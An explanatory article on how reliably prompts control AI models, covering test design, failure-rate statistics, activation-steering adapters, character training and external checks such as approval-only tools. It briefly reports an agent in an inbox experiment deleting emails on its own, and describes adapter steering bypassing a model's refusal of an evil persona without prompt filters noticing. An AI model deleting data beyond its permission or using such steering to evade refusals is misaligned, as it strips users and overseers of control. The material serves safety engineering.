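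Anthropic's 2023 test included two controls worth copying. The first gives the model only the relevant passage. If the model still fails, finding the passage isn't the problem. The second gives it the question with an unrelated passage. Claude still chose the right answer 34% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, so general knowledge or clues in the options must have helped. Without this control, a tester could mistake guesses for recall.

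Each question also has to identify one passage. "What is the publication date of this notice?" made sense when it accompanied a single notice, but it had no definite answer once the researchers joined a dozen notices into one document.

The average score can hide a serious weakness. If 53 cells have a success rate of 99% and one has 10%, the average is still 97.4%. That one cell might be the longest contracts with an outdated clause, which could be the cases the company cares about. A report on a prompt should therefore give the worst cell's success rate as well as the average.

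The worst cell needs to be retested with new trials, though, because its low score may be due to chance. If the true success rate is 95% in all 54 cells and each gets 20 trials, there is about a 58% chance that at least one cell will score 80% or lower.

### How much a perfect score proves

If a prompt fails with probability $p$, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which a perfect score would happen only 5% of the time:

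$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 20 trials, this gives $1 - 0.05^{1/20} \approx 13.9\%$. A handy approximation for larger tests is $3/n$.

| Trials, all successful | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single failure in 300 trials would raise the limit from 1.0% to about 1.6%.

In the contract example, 20 trials in each of the 54 cells add up to 1,080. If all of them succeed, the upper limit on the average failure rate is about 0.3%, but the limit for any one cell is still 13.9%. Lowering the limit to 1% for every cell would take 16,200 trials, so it makes sense to run a few trials in every cell first, then more in the cells that look weak or matter most.

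The formula also assumes that the trials resemble real use. Running one prompt 300 times on the same contract shows how consistent the model is on that contract, but gives little evidence about other contracts. Trials that share a beginning are also not independent, which was a limitation of the inbox experiment.

Whether a 1% failure rate is good enough depends on how often the situation comes up and how much harm a failure does. At that rate, an assistant that handles 50 contracts a day will make at least one mistake on about 39% of days. That may be fine for a first draft that a lawyer will read, but it would be unacceptable for sending payments.

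### How far a prompt can steer behaviour

Prompts have advantages over other ways of controlling a model. Anyone can write one in a few minutes, read its exact instructions, and change it if it doesn't work. With prompts, one model can follow different rules for different customers without separate training.

A prompt can also explain a rule, which may help the model apply it to cases the writer didn't foresee. Anthropic suggests replacing "NEVER use ellipses" with an explanation that a text-to-speech engine will read the answer aloud and can't pronounce ellipses. Given that explanation, Claude might also avoid tables and symbols.

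These advantages make prompts the natural first choice for tone, format and ordinary preferences. Prompts are a poor way to enforce a rule that must hold every time, because the model has to retrieve the rule, identify that it applies, and follow it at each step. Even an independent 0.1% risk of breaking the rule at each step gives a 63% chance of at least one violation in 1,000 steps.

### Changing the model's internal states

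Someone who runs a model can also steer it by changing its internal states, the vectors it computes for each token. *DIAL* describes a recent method that does this for instructions in ordinary language, with a numerical setting for how strongly the model should follow them.

The method starts from two sets of probabilities for the next token: one from the model without the instruction, and one with it. It combines them as

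$$\pi_\alpha \propto \pi_{\text{without}}^{\,1-\alpha}\;\pi_{\text{with}}^{\,\alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength. At 0 the instruction has no effect, at 1 it works like an ordinary prompt, and above 1 the model exaggerates it. Suppose the model has only two possible next words, and the instruction to write like Shakespeare raises the probability of "thee" from 10% to 40%. At a strength of 2, the two words get weights of $0.4^2/0.1 = 1.6$ and $0.6^2/0.9 = 0.4$, so the probability of "thee" becomes 80%.

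Computing both sets for every token is slow. The researchers therefore trained a small additional network, called an adapter, to reproduce the combined probabilities by adjusting the internal states in one layer. The adapter receives the instruction separately, so the prompt doesn't have to contain it. For Gemma-2-9B, training took about four hours on one graphics processor.

Since the adapter acts on every token, the instruction can't simply drop out of sight as a conversation grows. It still weakened in the ten-turn test. These are the concept scores, again from 0 to 2, including a version that trained a small change to the model's weights and set the concept with a line of text:

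| Method | First answer | Second answer | Tenth answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, first message only | 1.44 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| Trained weights, line in first answer only | 1.62 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| Adapter, every token | 1.55 | 1.13 | 0.69 |
| Prompt, every message | – | – | 1.27 |
| Trained weights, line in every answer | – | – | 1.35 |
| Prompt in every message, plus adapter | – | – | 1.62 |

The adapter's effect faded much less than that of a single instruction, but repeating the instruction worked better still. The adapter was trained only on single answers, which probably explains much of its decline. When the researchers put unrelated earlier turns before half of the training requests, its overall score, which also covers fluency and following the request, stayed between 1.33 and 1.49 throughout the conversation. That is about as good as repeating the instruction, which scored 1.34 in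 the tenth answer.

The adapter is also better at style than at detail. On Gemma, it expressed personas such as "humorous" nearly as strongly as a prompt did (91.4 against 92.5 out of 100). But it followed instructions to answer in a particular language only 12.9% of the time, compared with 93.5% for a prompt. Using both beat the prompt alone on five of six models in a standard test of checkable instructions, though the gain was clearly larger than chance on only three.

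Stronger steering can make answers less coherent and bypass a model's refusals. Phi-4-14B, a Microsoft model, refused when prompted to play an evil persona, scoring 0 out of 100 for that persona. With the adapter alone at double strength, and no such instruction in the prompt, the score rose to 24.4. Filters that inspect the prompt wouldn't detect this. *DIAL* describes the method as "not a verified safety mechanism" and tests it only on models with up to 14 billion parameters.

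### Training a character

Training can make a behaviour the model's default, so it doesn't depend on an instruction remaining in the prompt. In Chen's compaction experiment, for example, summarising the conversation did far less damage to general norms that models learn in training than to an organisation's own rules.

*Open Character Training* (2025) tests whether a model keeps its trained character when the prompt contains contrary text. The original model wrote the first answer as an ordinary assistant, and a trained version then had to respond to "Tell me more". Models trained only to imitate in-character answers went back to sounding like ordinary assistants more often than models also trained on generated text in which they reflect on their own character. A classifier recognised the character in the second group's answers with scores between 0.86 and 0.95 out of 1.

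This is encouraging, but a single follow-up is a much easier test than a long conversation. The table above shows that training doesn't automatically make a behaviour independent of the prompt. The model with trained weights had learned to depend on a line of text that set the concept, and it lost the concept almost as soon as that line was no longer at the start of its answer.

Training also affects how well later prompts work, so a persona prompt that works well on one model may do little on another. According to *PerMix-RLVR* (2026), models trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as maths, are much less sensitive to persona prompts than models that learned from example answers. This is useful when a badly chosen persona would otherwise lower accuracy, but these models become worse at playing a role when the user wants one. The paper proposes a training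 method that aims to keep models resistant to bad personas and still able to play a role.

Training is slower to change than a prompt and harder to inspect. A company that changes its refund policy can edit its prompt the same afternoon. If the model had learned the old policy in training, the company would have to retrain and retest it, and nobody could confirm by reading the weights that the old policy was gone. Training is therefore better suited to lasting norms and general character, and prompts to details that change, though either can fail.

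### Checks outside the model

An agent acts by sending requests to software, such as a request to delete an email. The software can check each request before carrying it out, then allow it, refuse it or ask a person. This check doesn't depend on what the model recalls. In the inbox experiment, if the agent's only deletion tool had added emails to a list for the user to approve, the agent could not have deleted anything by itself, whatever its summary left out.

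Anthropic's guidance on payments applies the same principle. It gives developers a block of rules for the system prompt, including one against sending any payment, but says the block "guides Claude and doesn't enforce anything". If an agent must never pay, Anthropic recommends giving it a tool that can only request a payment, and no tool that can move money. If the agent is supposed to pay, a person should approve each payment.

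The prompt must not prevent an approval check from working. Some payment tools wait for a person's approval after the model calls them. If the prompt also forbids Claude to start a payment, Claude should never call the tool, so the person never sees a request to approve. Anthropic therefore recommends adding a separate tool for requests or removing the ban from the prompt.

Checks can fail too. Blocking a "delete" tool achieves little if the agent can also run commands that delete files. People who have to approve hundreds of harmless requests may stop reading them. Their decisions also depend on the information they see, so a payment approval prompt should show the amount and recipient from the request itself rather than from the model's description of it.

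Software can enforce a rule exactly only if someone can state it exactly, as with "no payment above £500 without approval". For a rule that is harder to check, such as "don't mislead the customer", developers can use another model. OpenAI, for example, runs classifiers on GPT-5.6's output to look for misuse in biology and cybersecurity, and warns that they sometimes block legitimate work. Such a check doesn't depend on the first model recalling its instructions, but it makes its own mistakes and needs the same kind of testing as a prompt.
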